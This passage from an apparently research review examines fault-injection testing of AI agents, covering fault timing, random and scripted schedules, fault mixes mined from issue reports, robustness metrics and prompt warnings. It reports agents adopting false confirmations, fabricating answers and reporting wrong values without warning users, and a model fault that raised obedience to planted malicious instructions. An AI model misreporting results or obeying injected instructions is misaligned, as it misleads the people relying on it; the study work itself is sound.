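Some of the other faults support the stronger claim. In the return-date fault, the reply containing the false date also shows the outbound flight, which contradicts it. Agents had this evidence before using the date in all 149 runs, and they adopted the impossible date in every one. The wrong payment category was also contradicted within the same reply, and agents adopted it in 89 of 150 runs. They adopted the wrong item option in 15 of 25 runs when the evidence came before use and in 32 of 33 when it came after.

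These comparisons are descriptive, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Each agent's condition depended on what it chose to look up, and an agent careful enough to check may also be more careful about what it tells the customer.

Repeating a script didn't always reproduce the same test condition either. Three of the agents attempted their cases up to three times, and in 11 of 89 groups of attempts by the same agent at the same case, the condition changed between attempts.

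Small features of the interface affected the results more than chance did. In an experiment with four of the agents, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back. Runs with evidence before use fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. A developer who rewords a tool's output could therefore affect the result of a fault test without changing the fault or the model.

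He and colleagues also altered the reservation record to match the false confirmation. Adoption rose from 47 of the 56 runs to all 56. In the nine runs where the agent had resisted the fault, it apparently did so because of the contradicting record, not out of a general suspicion of success messages.

Timing also affects what counts as recovery. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the evidence too late, it no longer endorsed the false claim at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had the evidence in time and adopted the fault anyway, it still endorsed the claim. A score based on the agent's final statement would therefore be highest for agents that misinformed the customer first and corrected themselves later. It also wouldn't measure whether anyone had repaired the consequences, such as a hotel the customer booked for the wrong night in the meantime.

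Automated judges may miss cases where an agent adopts a false confirmation. One method for analysing traces detected 93% of these adoptions when contradicting evidence appeared before the agent used the confirmation and 90% when it appeared afterwards, but only 9% when it never appeared. With no contradiction in the trace, the judge had much the same grounds as the agent for accepting the confirmation.

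### The same fault early and late

Other experiments vary the position of the fault itself, whereas in SSCBench the agents determined when the evidence arrived. *When Messages Go Wrong* drops the same kind of message at different stages of a team's work. On administrative tasks, teams organised as a sequence or a hierarchy succeeded in 35 to 76% of runs when the lost message was an observation from a tool. They never succeeded when it was the handoff of evidence to the agent that verifies or decides. Flat teams, in which the evidence could still reach that agent by another path, succeeded in 94 to 100% of runs after losing the handoff.

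The effect of a loss depended on whether the system had a second copy of the information at that stage. Across all tasks, the three structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points when the loss occurred before the handoff, but flat teams did better by more than 66 points when it occurred at the handoff. The results from the first two structures therefore don't show that late faults are worse.

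In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) examined early and late mistakes in agents that operate Android phones. They recorded mistakes that agents made without injected faults, restored the phone to the same state, and let other agents continue from there. This let them compare two remedies: rewinding the agent to just before the mistake, and leaving the mistake in place but supplying one correct next action.

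| Steps before the mistake | Cases | Gain from rewinding | Gain from a correct next action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | 116 | +8.8 points | −1.0 points |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | +7.7 points | +7.6 points |
| 7 or more | 96 | +3.4 points | +5.9 points |

Rewinding was clearly better for the earliest mistakes, and supplying an action was somewhat better for the latest. The advantage shifted by 12.2 points between the top and bottom rows (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 20.8). The gain in the last column is measured against supplying a wrong action, so it may overstate the benefit over leaving the agent alone.

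The rewinding column can also be read as a measure of the damage a mistake did, because it compares agents that start just before the mistake with agents that start just after it. On that reading, late mistakes did less damage than early ones. One possible reason is that an agent whose first mistake comes at step 8 has already done seven things right and probably understands the task. Early and late mistakes may also differ in kind, because they occurred naturally. A tester could avoid that problem by injecting the same fault at both points.

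Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, introduced the fault at the same point in each run and varied the timing of the response. Their agent, built on the small open model Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through each run, they replaced the agent's observation with the one from two actions earlier. After a further 0, 1, 2 or 4 actions, they split the run into two copies with the same history. In one copy the agent looked at its surroundings again (a "refresh"), and in the other it continued without doing so. They also removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, so any difference between the copies was due to the refresh.

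The refresh was more useful after a stale observation than after a correct one. The difference was 14 points when the refresh came immediately, and 18, 15 and 14 points when it came after one, two and four actions. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the value of a refresh depends on timing, but these figures only weakly support that. The interval around the first difference alone runs from 2 to 25 points, so the true difference could easily be the same at all four delays. A second set of 100 tasks gave a difference of only 4 points, with an interval that included zero.

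Over 106 tasks, refreshing after a stale observation rescued 17 runs that would have failed and ruined 10 that would have succeeded, so the net gain of seven understates how many outcomes changed. The rescued agents also may not have learned anything from the refresh. In a separate comparison, the refresh rescued ten tasks, and a version that hid the new observation from the agent rescued eight of the same ten. The extra action may just have changed what a stuck agent did next, so recovery after a second look doesn't show that the agent noticed the fault.

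### What the agent has already done

How much an agent has done that it can't undo may be a better measure of lateness than the step number. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because the agent can delete it. Booking a ticket is compensable, because the agent can cancel it, but perhaps only for a fee. A settled payment is irreversible. They argue that if new information conflicts with a compensable action, some cost is unavoidable, and that if it conflicts with an irreversible one, no planner can fully satisfy the new requirements.

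The new information in their experiments is a user's change of plan, such as from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, rather than a tool fault. But the two are similar in structure, because an agent that discovers a fault late also learns that some of its finished work rests on a false premise.

Zhai and colleagues varied when the change arrived and kept its content the same. They compared an algorithm that goes back only as far as the first conflicting action with one that undoes everything and restarts. The table shows the average number of completed steps each algorithm threw away.

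| When the change arrived | Back to the first conflict | Full restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any compensable or irreversible action | 0 | 0 |
| Just after the first one | 0.49 | 5.33 |
| About 90% of the way through | 1.28 | 6.67 |
| After all of them | 2.10 | 7.67 |

When the change came at the latest point, all the methods produced work of similar quality, scoring between 2.89 and 3.11 on a five-point scale. By then, even a full restart couldn't undo what had happened.

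All 8,400 of these runs used a simulated model that follows fixed rules, so they test the two algorithms but not whether a real agent would notice the conflict or plan sensibly after it. Zhai and colleagues also ran real models, including DeepSeek-V3, but in those runs the change always came immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action, so they can't be used to compare early changes with late ones.

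The results appear to disagree with those of the phone experiment mostly because the two studies used different measures. Lim and colleagues measured whether the agent eventually succeeded, and Zhai and colleagues measured how much work it lost. Both matter for the booking agent, which might discover late that an update is missing and still get the customer onto the right flight, but only after paying for a cancellation.

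### On either side of a write

When an agent's action changes something, shifting a fault by a fraction of a second can reverse the correct response. Suppose the booking agent sends a payment request and gets no reply. If the connection failed before the payment went through, the agent should try again, but if it failed afterwards, trying again charges the customer twice. The agent can't tell these cases apart from the missing reply, so a script that specifies only "the payment tool times out" omits the most important part of the test, which is whether the payment went through.

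Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected interruptions at declared points around such writes. Some crashes came after the system had reserved an action but before the action reached the target. Others came after the target had changed but before the system had recorded the action as done. In a third set of interruptions, the write succeeded but the reply was lost or delayed. A separate record at the target showed what had happened.

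Xu captured 96 model responses in advance and replayed them through different versions of the surrounding software, in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. No model reacted to any of the faults. The experiment therefore tests the software that carries out an agent's actions, and it compares several ways of protecting a write:

- The simplest versions kept no lasting record of each action. After crashes and repeated deliveries, they changed the target more than once in 117 of 200 trials.
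- The full version gave every action a fixed identifier and relied on the target to ignore repeats, a property called idempotency. It never changed the target twice in those 200 trials. After an interruption, it also asked the target what had happened, a step that Xu calls reconciliation.
- A version with the identifiers but without reconciliation also produced no duplicates. But in all 100 trials with a crash just after the write, it couldn't determine whether the write had taken place.

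The third version explains the paper's title. Preventing a double payment is different from knowing whether the customer has paid. A test that counts only duplicates would give the second and third versions the same score.

The results also depended on the kind of write. When the reply was lost or delayed, the simplest versions repeated the effect in all 66 trials that added an alert or updated a ticket, but in none of the 34 trials that moved a case from one stage to another. In those 34 trials, the target rejected any attempt to make the same move twice. If an agent were tested only on guarded actions like these, its retries would look safe because the target blocked the duplicates.

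With this protection, the full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu injected faults into its own record-keeping, because it marked an action as finished only when it had the required evidence.

### One fault or many

In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues varied persistence with two settings, transient and permanent. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the project page of a tool that corrupts the replies of the language model itself, defines four:

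| Schedule | Calls that fail | Average faults in a ten-call run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single | One, and then no more | 1 |
| Burst | The first three | 3 |
| Intermittent | Each call with a 30% chance | 3 |
| Persistent | Every call | 10 |

The last column, which follows from the definitions if the agent always makes ten calls, shows that these schedules differ in the number of faults as well as in their duration. An agent might do worse under the persistent schedule than under the single one because the fault lasts, or just because there are ten times as many faults. Comparing burst with intermittent is more useful because both average the same number of faults over ten calls, but the burst puts all of them at the start. Even so, about 3% of intermittent runs (0.7¹⁰) would contain no fault.

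Persistent faults did the most damage, lowering the share of programming tasks solved at the first attempt by up to 62 percentage points. They also erased most of the differences between agent systems, which isn't surprising, since a system has no working path left if every reply from its model is faulty. ToolMaze's permanent faults break one tool and often leave another route, so they can still test whether an agent finds it. When every model reply is faulty, a test is useful mainly for checking whether the system stops and reports the problem or returns something wrong.

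According to the description of its software package, AgentChaos also found that a single early fault could lower success by up to 84% in pipelines, where each agent builds on the output of the one before. This is higher than the maximum for a fault on every call, but the two figures probably come from different sets of faults and tasks and shouldn't be compared. The result about early faults is plausible, since a pipeline has few chances to replace a bad plan.

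On the project page, the ranking of the systems changes with the underlying model. MapCoder, the pipeline system, always lost the most on one set of programming problems, by 46 to 49 points, but a system in which agents debate each other lost the second most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2. These figures don't support the page's further conclusion that a system's architecture determines its robustness, which it bases on the ranking being identical for all four models.

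Dealing with one fault may change how an agent handles later faults in the same run. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 1,403 mistakes that computer-use and web agents made without fault injection. The agents recovered from 725 of them unaided, often within a few steps. Duan and colleagues also paired mistakes that an agent had overcome with later ones in the same run, and report that an earlier recovery can help with later mistakes of the same type.

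This evidence is observational, and a capable agent on an easy task would tend to recover both times even without such an effect. But if the effect is real and extends to injected faults, the third fault in a burst is an easier test than the first. The falling scores that Hu and colleagues found with two and four fault events would then reflect both the added damage and some benefit from practice.

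### Separating timing from length and fault type

A fault's position is hard to vary on its own. Longer tasks have more late steps, so comparing early and late faults can amount to comparing short and long tasks. Kraishan's rule of injecting the fault halfway through the user's messages adjusts for length, but it gives each task only one position, so any effect of position is mixed with differences between the tasks.

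Even within one task, a late fault leaves fewer steps in which the false information can spread, which makes it look less harmful than an early one. It also leaves the agent fewer steps to recover before any step limit ends the run, which makes it look more harmful. SSCBench stops runs after 30 to 60 steps, depending on the fault type. A tester comparing positions could give the agent the same number of steps after the fault in every run.

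Fault type is often tied to timing too. A booking agent searches for flights before it changes a reservation, so stale search results tend to come early and suppressed updates late. If the agent handles the search fault better, the reason could be the fault's type or its timing. Some designs also tie type to persistence. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, certain fault types could clear on a retry and others never did, so the differences between types partly reflect whether retrying could work. Iannillo and colleagues avoid this by keeping persistence as a separate part of the injector's state, and AgentChaos combines each of its six basic fault types with all four schedules.

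The experiments that isolate timing best achieve it in different ways, and each leaves something else uncontrolled:

| Study | Varied | Held constant | Still uncontrolled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lim and colleagues | Steps before the mistake | Phone state and history for all agents | Kind of mistake |
| Xiao and colleagues | Delay before the refresh | Task, fault and earlier history | Steps left after the refresh |
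| Zhai and colleagues | Arrival of the change | Content of the change | Behaviour of a real model |
| Xu | Side of the write | The action the model proposed | The model's reaction to the fault |

Zhai and colleagues also varied length alone in another 3,780 simulated runs, with plans up to six times as long as the originals. The waste from going back to the first conflict stayed flat, while the waste from a full restart grew in proportion to the plan's length. In a 60-step plan, a restart discarded about 40 steps. If a tester using full restarts compared late faults in long tasks with early faults in short ones, they would find a large effect of timing, but much of it would be due to length.

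## Experiments with random faults and with fault mixes drawn from incident reports

A random schedule leaves the moment and type of each fault to chance, but the tester still decides a good deal in advance:

1. a list of possible faults
2. a weight for each one, which is its share of the faults drawn
3. a rate, which is the chance that any one call draws a fault
4. a persistence rule, which says how long a drawn fault lasts
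5. a seed, so that the draws can be repeated

At each tool call, the injector draws one random number to decide whether a fault occurs and, if so, a second to choose which. Suppose faults occur on 20% of calls, and 30% of faults are timeouts and 2% are empty replies. Each call then has a 6% chance of a timeout and a 0.4% chance of an empty reply. Among runs with ten calls, about 46% will include a timeout and about 4% an empty reply. A tester who runs 25 such tasks once each should expect to see an empty reply in about one of them.

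### One seed, two agents, different faults

Two agents with the same seed get the same random numbers, but not necessarily the same faults. In the example below, any number under 0.20 causes a fault. Both booking agents do the same job, except that the second looks up the customer first.

| Draw | Random number | Fault? | First agent's call | Second agent's call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.62 | No | Search flights | Look up customer |
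| 2 | 0.08 | Yes | Update reservation | Search flights |
| 3 | 0.71 | No | Read reservation | Update reservation |
| 4 | 0.35 | No | (finished) | Read reservation |

The first agent has to cope with a failed update and the second with a failed search, which is probably much easier. Averaging over many seeds evens out this kind of luck, but an agent that makes more calls will still face more faults on average.

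*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* compares recovery methods on matched schedules, with the same faults on the same tasks for every method. This is easier to arrange than in most agent tests because the main benchmark uses deterministic tools and compares control software, not live models that choose their own calls.

### A fault mix mined from issue reports

Most testers choose their weights by judgement, but Iannillo and colleagues estimated theirs from reported problems. One of them, Roberto Natella, had earlier studied how representative injected faults are in conventional software.

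They collected discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers, taking up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each. After filtering, 57,240 threads remained. GPT-4o classified each thread by the failure's type and persistence. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 threads by hand and agreed closely with each other on both classifications.

Only 14,829 of the threads described failures, and 13,824 of those had a clear failure type and persistence. Each combination of type and persistence was weighted by its share of the 13,824.

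| Failure | Share of draws | How the injector produces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error message | 71.2% | Returns an error in place of the result |
| Wrong content | 13.7% | Replaces about a third of the words with random values |
| No reply | 8.2% | Hangs indefinitely |
| Invalid format | 4.0% | Converts the result to the wrong data type |
| Delay | 1.5% | Waits 30 seconds |
| Minor mistake | 1.4% | Changes single characters in 8% of the words |

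The shares in the second column come from the reports, but the researchers set the severities in the third column by hand. Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the mix, intermittent ones 8.0% and transient ones 0.75%.

The experiment used 25 tasks, each with one tool server, and two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each model ran in three agent frameworks, with three seeds and under three conditions: no injection layer, a layer that did nothing, and a layer that injected the mined mix. That makes 1,350 runs, 450 of them with injection on. Another model graded each finished run, and unfinished runs scored zero.

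The average score for completing the task fell by 60%, from 8.08 out of 10 with the idle layer to 3.23 with faults. Unfinished runs explain little of this drop, because the score still fell by 57% among pairs in which the agent finished both times.

### What the fall in score measures

The fall is large, but it is probably weaker evidence about how well agents recover than it seems. The injector drew a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to any tool, so in most runs with faults no tool ever worked properly. A typical bug report concerns one broken function, and an agent that meets such a bug in deployment may be able to use another tool.

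When every tool was broken, an agent mostly had to know the answer already to score well. In a task about upcoming AI conferences, an agent gave up on its tools, answered from memory and scored 9.4. In a map task, another agent told the user that the search tool was unavailable and suggested a different approach. It scored zero on every measure, although many users would prefer that reply to a guess.

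In runs where at least one fault fired, the number of faults had no detectable effect on the score. This makes sense if the first fault had already disabled everything.

In 55 of the 450 runs, no fault fired. The agent made no tool call in 29 of them, and in the other 26 the injector drew an intermittent fault that never became active. The 55 runs averaged 6.93, against 2.72 for runs with at least one fault. Excluding them increases the drop in score from 60% to 67%. They aren't a fair control group, however, because agents tend to skip the tools on tasks they can do without them. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.3 for completing the task, but it never encountered a fault, so the score isn't evidence of resilience.

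### Model size and framework

The paper's title claims that scale does not improve fault tolerance, and its evidence is that the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score. The estimated difference in that share is −0.009, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.39 to 0.37, is wide enough to allow a considerable advantage for either model. The larger model finished fewer of the runs with faults (91.1% against 95.6%), though about half of that gap was also present without faults, and its answers scored higher when it did finish.

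The study tested only two models, both from one family and neither close to the strongest current agents. The design also gave a better model few chances to do better, since greater skill can help an agent find another route or spot a suspicious value but can't get a response from a server that is down.

Iannillo and colleagues suggest that the framework around the model matters more than the model's size. They call the evidence for this suggestive, which seems right. LangChain's scores fell least, but the difference was barely significant against one of the other two frameworks and not significant against the other. The number of faults also differed, averaging 8.6 per run in one framework, compared with 2.3 and 1.8 in the other two.

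After a faulty call, agents switched to a different tool 57% of the time, stopped calling tools 22% of the time and retried the same tool 21% of the time. The researchers also read the larger model's written reasoning in one framework and found no case where it correctly distinguished a permanent fault from a transient one. It usually attributed the failure to the parameters it had passed and tried a small variation. In another framework, an agent wrote that it might lack permission and could stop, but it kept trying until it ran out of turns.

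### The drawn mix and the delivered mix

A weight controls how often the injector picks a fault, which can differ greatly from how often the agent encounters it. Intermittent faults had 8.0% of the weight but accounted for only 6 of the 1,905 faults that fired, while permanent faults accounted for 99.5%. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about intermittent faults.

Part of the reason is that the researchers based the chance of an intermittent fault firing on the ratio of intermittent to permanent fault reports. For error messages, 669 intermittent and 9,075 permanent reports led to a 2.2% chance of firing per call. But the number of reports about intermittent errors doesn't measure how often such an error occurs in a tool that has it, and even a tool that fails on every third call counts as intermittent. The injector also implemented the schedule differently from the original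 design, which made these faults even rarer. Since the median run with injection made only two tool calls, most intermittent faults never fired.

Permanent wrong content, by contrast, was overrepresented, with 12.5% of the weight but 28.9% of the faults delivered. This was partly chance, because the injector drew it in 74 runs when about 53 were expected. Agents also carry on when they receive plausible but wrong content, whereas they may soon give up after an error message, so runs with wrong content averaged 7.5 faults and runs with error messages averaged 4.2.

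### Why issue reports are a skewed sample

A failure ends up in an issue report only if somebody notices it, connects it to the tool and thinks it worth describing. Permanent errors easily meet all three conditions. A transient timeout has often cleared before anyone could write about it, and a maintainer who can't reproduce a problem has little to work with. Silent faults may never be reported because nobody knows they happened.

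An invented example shows how far this can distort a mix. Suppose a service has 1,000 transient timeouts a day and users report one in 10,000 of them, or one every ten days. A permanent bug causes ten failures a day and users report one in ten, or one a day. The permanent bug produces ten times as many reports as the timeouts but a hundredth as many failures.

Reports also don show the total number of tool calls, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. That 14,829 of 57,240 threads describe failures doesn't imply that a quarter of tool calls fail, since people don't open threads about calls that worked. One thread might represent a problem that affected a single developer or thousands of customers.

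Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge the bias and call their mix a stress profile, meaning a deliberately harsh test. They add that its shape is in line with a study of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions, in which 61.4% were solid, reproducible faults. The study is weak support because its figure is 30 points lower than theirs, and a reproducible fault isn't the same as a permanent one. A bug that appears only for passengers with two surnames is reproducible, but most calls to the tool will succeed.

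Temporary faults are probably more common in deployment than the figure of 91.3% permanent suggests, partly because operators repair or replace tools that never work. The size of the difference is unknown and can't be determined from issue reports.

### An assumed mix of temporary errors

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each call a 20% chance of a fault. They assumed a fault mix of 30% timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits, 15% network errors and 10% damaged or empty replies. Most of these faults can clear on a retry.

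They measure fault robustness as a ratio:

R = min(accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, 1)

If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in clean runs and 72 with faults, its ratio R is 72/80 = 0.90. A weaker agent that goes from 40 tasks to 38 gets 0.95, so it counts as more robust even though it solves only about half as many tasks under faults. The ratio is meant to separate robustness from ability, so it is a poor guide to which agent to deploy.

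Because the ratio is capped at 1, an agent that faults don't affect will average slightly below 1. Its score with faults will sometimes be a little higher by chance and sometimes a little lower, and the cap removes only the increases. Small samples make this bias larger. The study uses 26 tasks from τ-bench, and in a single pass, an agent that solves 20 of them without faults loses 0.05 from its ratio for each fewer task it solves with faults.

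Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most had ratios near 1 on τ-bench and high ones on GAIA, a set of 165 research and web-browsing tasks. Rewording the instructions hurt some models much more than the faults did. The researchers call it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but have trouble with changes in phrasing.

A simpler explanation may be that the experiments followed the paper's pseudocode, in which the injector retries after a fault, rather than its text, in which the agent does. In the pseudocode, when a call draws a fault, the injector makes up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees the fault only if all three fail, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%. The chance that a call ends in a visible fault would then be 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2.1%.

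A run with ten calls then has only a 19% chance of at least one visible fault. An agent that failed every time it saw a fault would still have a ratio of about 0.81, or about 0.90 if its tasks took five calls. A reworded instruction, by contrast, affects every run. Good recovery could explain the high ratios, but they would be fairly high without it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their faults cover only a small part of what agents meet in deployment.

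In the study based on issue reports, the same calculation with average scores gives 3.23/8.08 = 0.40. The tasks, models and scoring all differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. But in one study most runs had no working tool, while in the other perhaps four in five had no visible fault. This difference alone could produce a wide gap between equally capable agents.

### The luck of the retry

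Independent random draws also make retrying look more effective than it is. Suppose a call has just failed, and each new attempt fails with probability 0.4 regardless of what happened before. An agent that retries up to twice without understanding the fault will then succeed with probability 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If the fault were permanent, both retries would fail.

The result of such a test therefore depends heavily on the tester's mix of faults. Only 8.7% of the faults in the mix mined from incident reports are non-permanent. If the retrying agent recovers from 84% of those, it recovers from about 7% of all the faults drawn (8.7% × 0.84), even though it behaves just as it did in the test where it scored 84%.

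Real faults are rarely independent from one call to the next. When a server is overloaded, an immediate retry is likely to fail for the same reason as the first call, and it adds to the load. A rate limit usually lasts for a set period. A tester can reproduce this by giving the fault a duration and letting retries succeed only afterwards, so that an agent benefits from waiting before it retries.

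In the matched test of recovery methods, blind retrying did worst when attempts were scarce. With one recovery attempt allowed, software that only retried completed 85.3% of tasks, while software that matched its response to the fault completed 94.0%. The likely reason, according to *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators*, is that a retry can fix a timeout, but stale information needs refreshing and a malformed request needs repair.

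### Turning up the fault level

*ReliabilityBench*, by Aayush Gupta, defines four levels of fault intensity:

| Level | Calls that draw a fault | Main faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | Timeouts, delays, empty replies |
| 0.2 | 17.5% | Timeouts, rate limits, partial or stale data, changed formats |
| 0.3 | 27.5% | Changed formats, cascading failures, dropped connections, hard rate limits |

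Raising the level changes both the kinds of fault and their frequency. If an agent did much worse at 0.3 than at 0.1, we couldn't tell from the table whether more faults or more severe ones were the cause. This problem hasn't arisen yet because the published experiments used only levels 0 and 0.2.

Gupta also tested fault types separately, with 80 runs for each. Agents completed 79 runs with timeouts only, 78 with partial replies only, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits only. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage and suggests that a variety of faults may help agents adapt. Both conclusions rest on differences of only a few runs, and the second on a difference of two runs.

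The good result for timeouts is also less impressive than it looks. The injector makes a new random draw at every call, so the chance that a call and two retries all time out is 0.175³, or about 0.5%. Almost any agent that retries will therefore get past the timeouts. The models tested were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old by now, but retries would help a newer model in the same way.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's benchmark of the same name, which uses a simulated smartphone on which time passes while the agent thinks. In the "noise" version of its tasks, tools fail at random or change the form of their inputs, and irrelevant events such as spam emails arrive while the agent works. By default, each tool call has a 10% chance of failing and ten random events occur per minute, according to *ARE* (2025), a paper on the platform that runs the benchmark.

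Claude Sonnet 4 completed 31.2% of tasks with no noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% with the default level and 8.1% with high noise. The drop at the highest level is too large to be chance, but the experiment increased tool failures and extra messages together, so either or both could have caused it. The rise from no noise to low noise is probably variation between runs. *ARE* also reports 27.7% for the same model in what appears to be the same default setting, almost four points higher than the figure above.

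### Random damage inside the model

The faults described so far all affected tools or messages. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* studies faults in the model itself, which a memory error in a graphics processor could cause. At the start of each faulty run, the researchers picked one of the model's billions of weights at random and flipped two of its bits, which stayed flipped for the whole run. They recorded 6,814 runs across three benchmarks and 218 tasks, including runs without faults.

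The average effect on accuracy was small. With Qwen3.6-27B, the main model, exact-match accuracy on smart-home tasks fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Output increased more, by an average of 51.3% on the same benchmark. Most of the extra output came from a few runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached its limit. Agents never recovered from these episodes. They did better after malformed tool calls, because the tool returned an error they could correct. Qwen3.6-27B still completed the task in 24% of runs with a malformed call.

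The most worrying result, which the averages hid, concerned how often agents obeyed malicious instructions planted in the data they read. Averaged across random faults, the success rate of these attacks on Qwen3.6-27B changed only from 32.7% to 32.5%. The researchers then picked one fault that had made the agent obey such instructions, kept it in the model and reran all the security tasks. The attack success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, while the agent did its ordinary work as well as before. On tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, the rate rose from 57% to 92%.

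The researchers chose this single fault because it had already done harm, so it provides little evidence of how common such faults are. But its effect extended well beyond the run in which they found it, and a study that reported only the average over random faults would have missed that effect.

### Do random draws find more than scripts?

None of these studies gave random and scripted faults the same number of runs on the same agents, so they don't compare the two directly. Some arithmetic helps show where each has the advantage.

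Random draws are useful for testing combinations of faults. A task with ten calls and five types of fault has 50 possible single faults and 1,125 possible pairs that affect different calls. Few testers would write a script for every pair, and they might skip an important one because it seems unlikely. A random schedule samples the pairs without anyone having to think of them, and recording the seed gives the tester a good chance of reproducing any failure.

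Experiments with randomly drawn faults are bad at catching rare events. Suppose a booking agent charges a customer twice only when a particular type of fault hits the payment call. If each call has a 20% chance of a fault and 5% of faults are of this type, the double charge can occur in 1% of runs. A hundred random runs have a 63% chance of including the fault, and a tester needs about 300 for a 95% chance. A tester who already suspects the payment call can script the fault to occur in every run that reaches it.

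Testers can also combine random and scripted injection by searching at random and then repeating what they find under controlled conditions, as the researchers did with the damaged model. They could also guide the search by testing more faults on calls that move money or delete records. A guided search finds dangerous faults sooner, but its failure rate no longer estimates how often the agent would fail in normal use, because the tester has deliberately favored the calls where faults do the most harm.

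Both approaches inject only faults that somebody has written down and programmed, although random draws vary their timing and combination. Even the list mined from 57,240 threads has gaps. Iannillo and colleagues note that their wrong-content faults don't include truncated replies or results with missing items. In the scripted experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, truncated replies led agents to fabricate answers more often than any other fault did. The experiments by Iannillo and colleagues could not have revealed that weakness with any random seed.

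## Studies of whether agents expect or recognise a test

A random schedule keeps an agent from knowing when a fault will occur, but the agent may still expect faults. The prompt may warn that tools can fail, the fault may look artificial, or the setting may look like a test. The developers may also have trained the agent on published faults. Any of these could make the agent behave better or worse than it would in deployment.

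### Warnings in the prompt

Early evidence suggested that a short warning helps a great deal. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems along with output from a deliberately broken calculator, whose answers had a wrong digit, size or sign but no error message. Some prompts included the warning "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and an instruction to verify the output. When the models reasoned step by step, this disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's share of correct answers from 46% to 81%. GPT-4 improved only from 86% to 89%, because it already rejected most of the wrong outputs without the disclaimer.

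Some of this was probably general distrust. In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's outputs, half of which were correct. When warned, the smaller models also rejected many correct outputs. With the disclaimer, GPT-3.5's accuracy in judging the outputs rose from 79% to 86% when it answered directly, but fell slightly, from 70% to 67%, when it reasoned step by step.

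Sun and colleagues also tried the disclaimer on natural errors, made by the object detector and action planner of a simulated household robot. The disclaimer changed the models' F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, by −2 to +6 points, and usually by no more than one. Warnings may therefore help less with natural failures than with injected ones. But the tasks also differ in that a model can check a sum by redoing it and has no similar way to check what a robot's camera saw.

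Later results vary widely. The largest effect comes from ToolMaze, where a warning greatly improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery from transient silent faults. In Kraishan's experiment, an instruction to check every result had no measurable effect. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found something in between when they corrupted the results of three tools and tested extra instructions on six models:

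| Extra instruction | Wrong search results adopted | Wrong sub-agent summaries adopted | Wrong code outputs adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |

When the tools worked properly, however, the instruction to compare lowered accuracy by 3.3 points with search and 4.4 points with summaries.

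The spread is probably due in part to how visible the errors were. ToolMaze's silent faults are so blatant that an agent can spot them as soon as it looks. The baseline prompts also differed. Kraishan's standard prompt already told agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so the extra line added to an existing hint.

Another reason, according to Kraishan, is that the models in the calculator study judged a single output on request, whereas an agent has to notice an anomaly while carrying out a plan. Yang and colleagues found some evidence for this. In their tests, models adopted wrong code outputs in 40.2% of cases when they called the tool themselves, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. For search results, the source made almost no difference. The calculator study pasted the tool's output into the prompt, so it may have tested the easier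 case.

A lack of suspicion may not be the main obstacle. Two Qwen models that show their full reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a wrong code output. Across all 14 models that Yang and colleagues tested, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted wrong search results or code outputs warned the user. Prompting an agent to expect faults does little if it already notices the problem and still reports the wrong number.

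A warning makes a test unrealistic if it appears only in the test prompt, because the score then describes an agent that customers will never use. If an airline also keeps the warning in its booking agent's prompt, the warned score is the relevant one.

### Faults that look artificial

Small details can reveal that a fault was injected. A timeout message might report a 30-second wait when the timestamps are one second apart, or a simulated error from an airline's software might use wording that the real software never produces. The injection software can also leave traces. Iannillo and colleagues tag injected responses with a fault header as a safeguard against misuse, but the tag would reveal the fault if the model saw it. Zhang and colleagues have a similar concern about programs that diagnose faults from recorded runs, so they remove all injection markers before the diagnosis.

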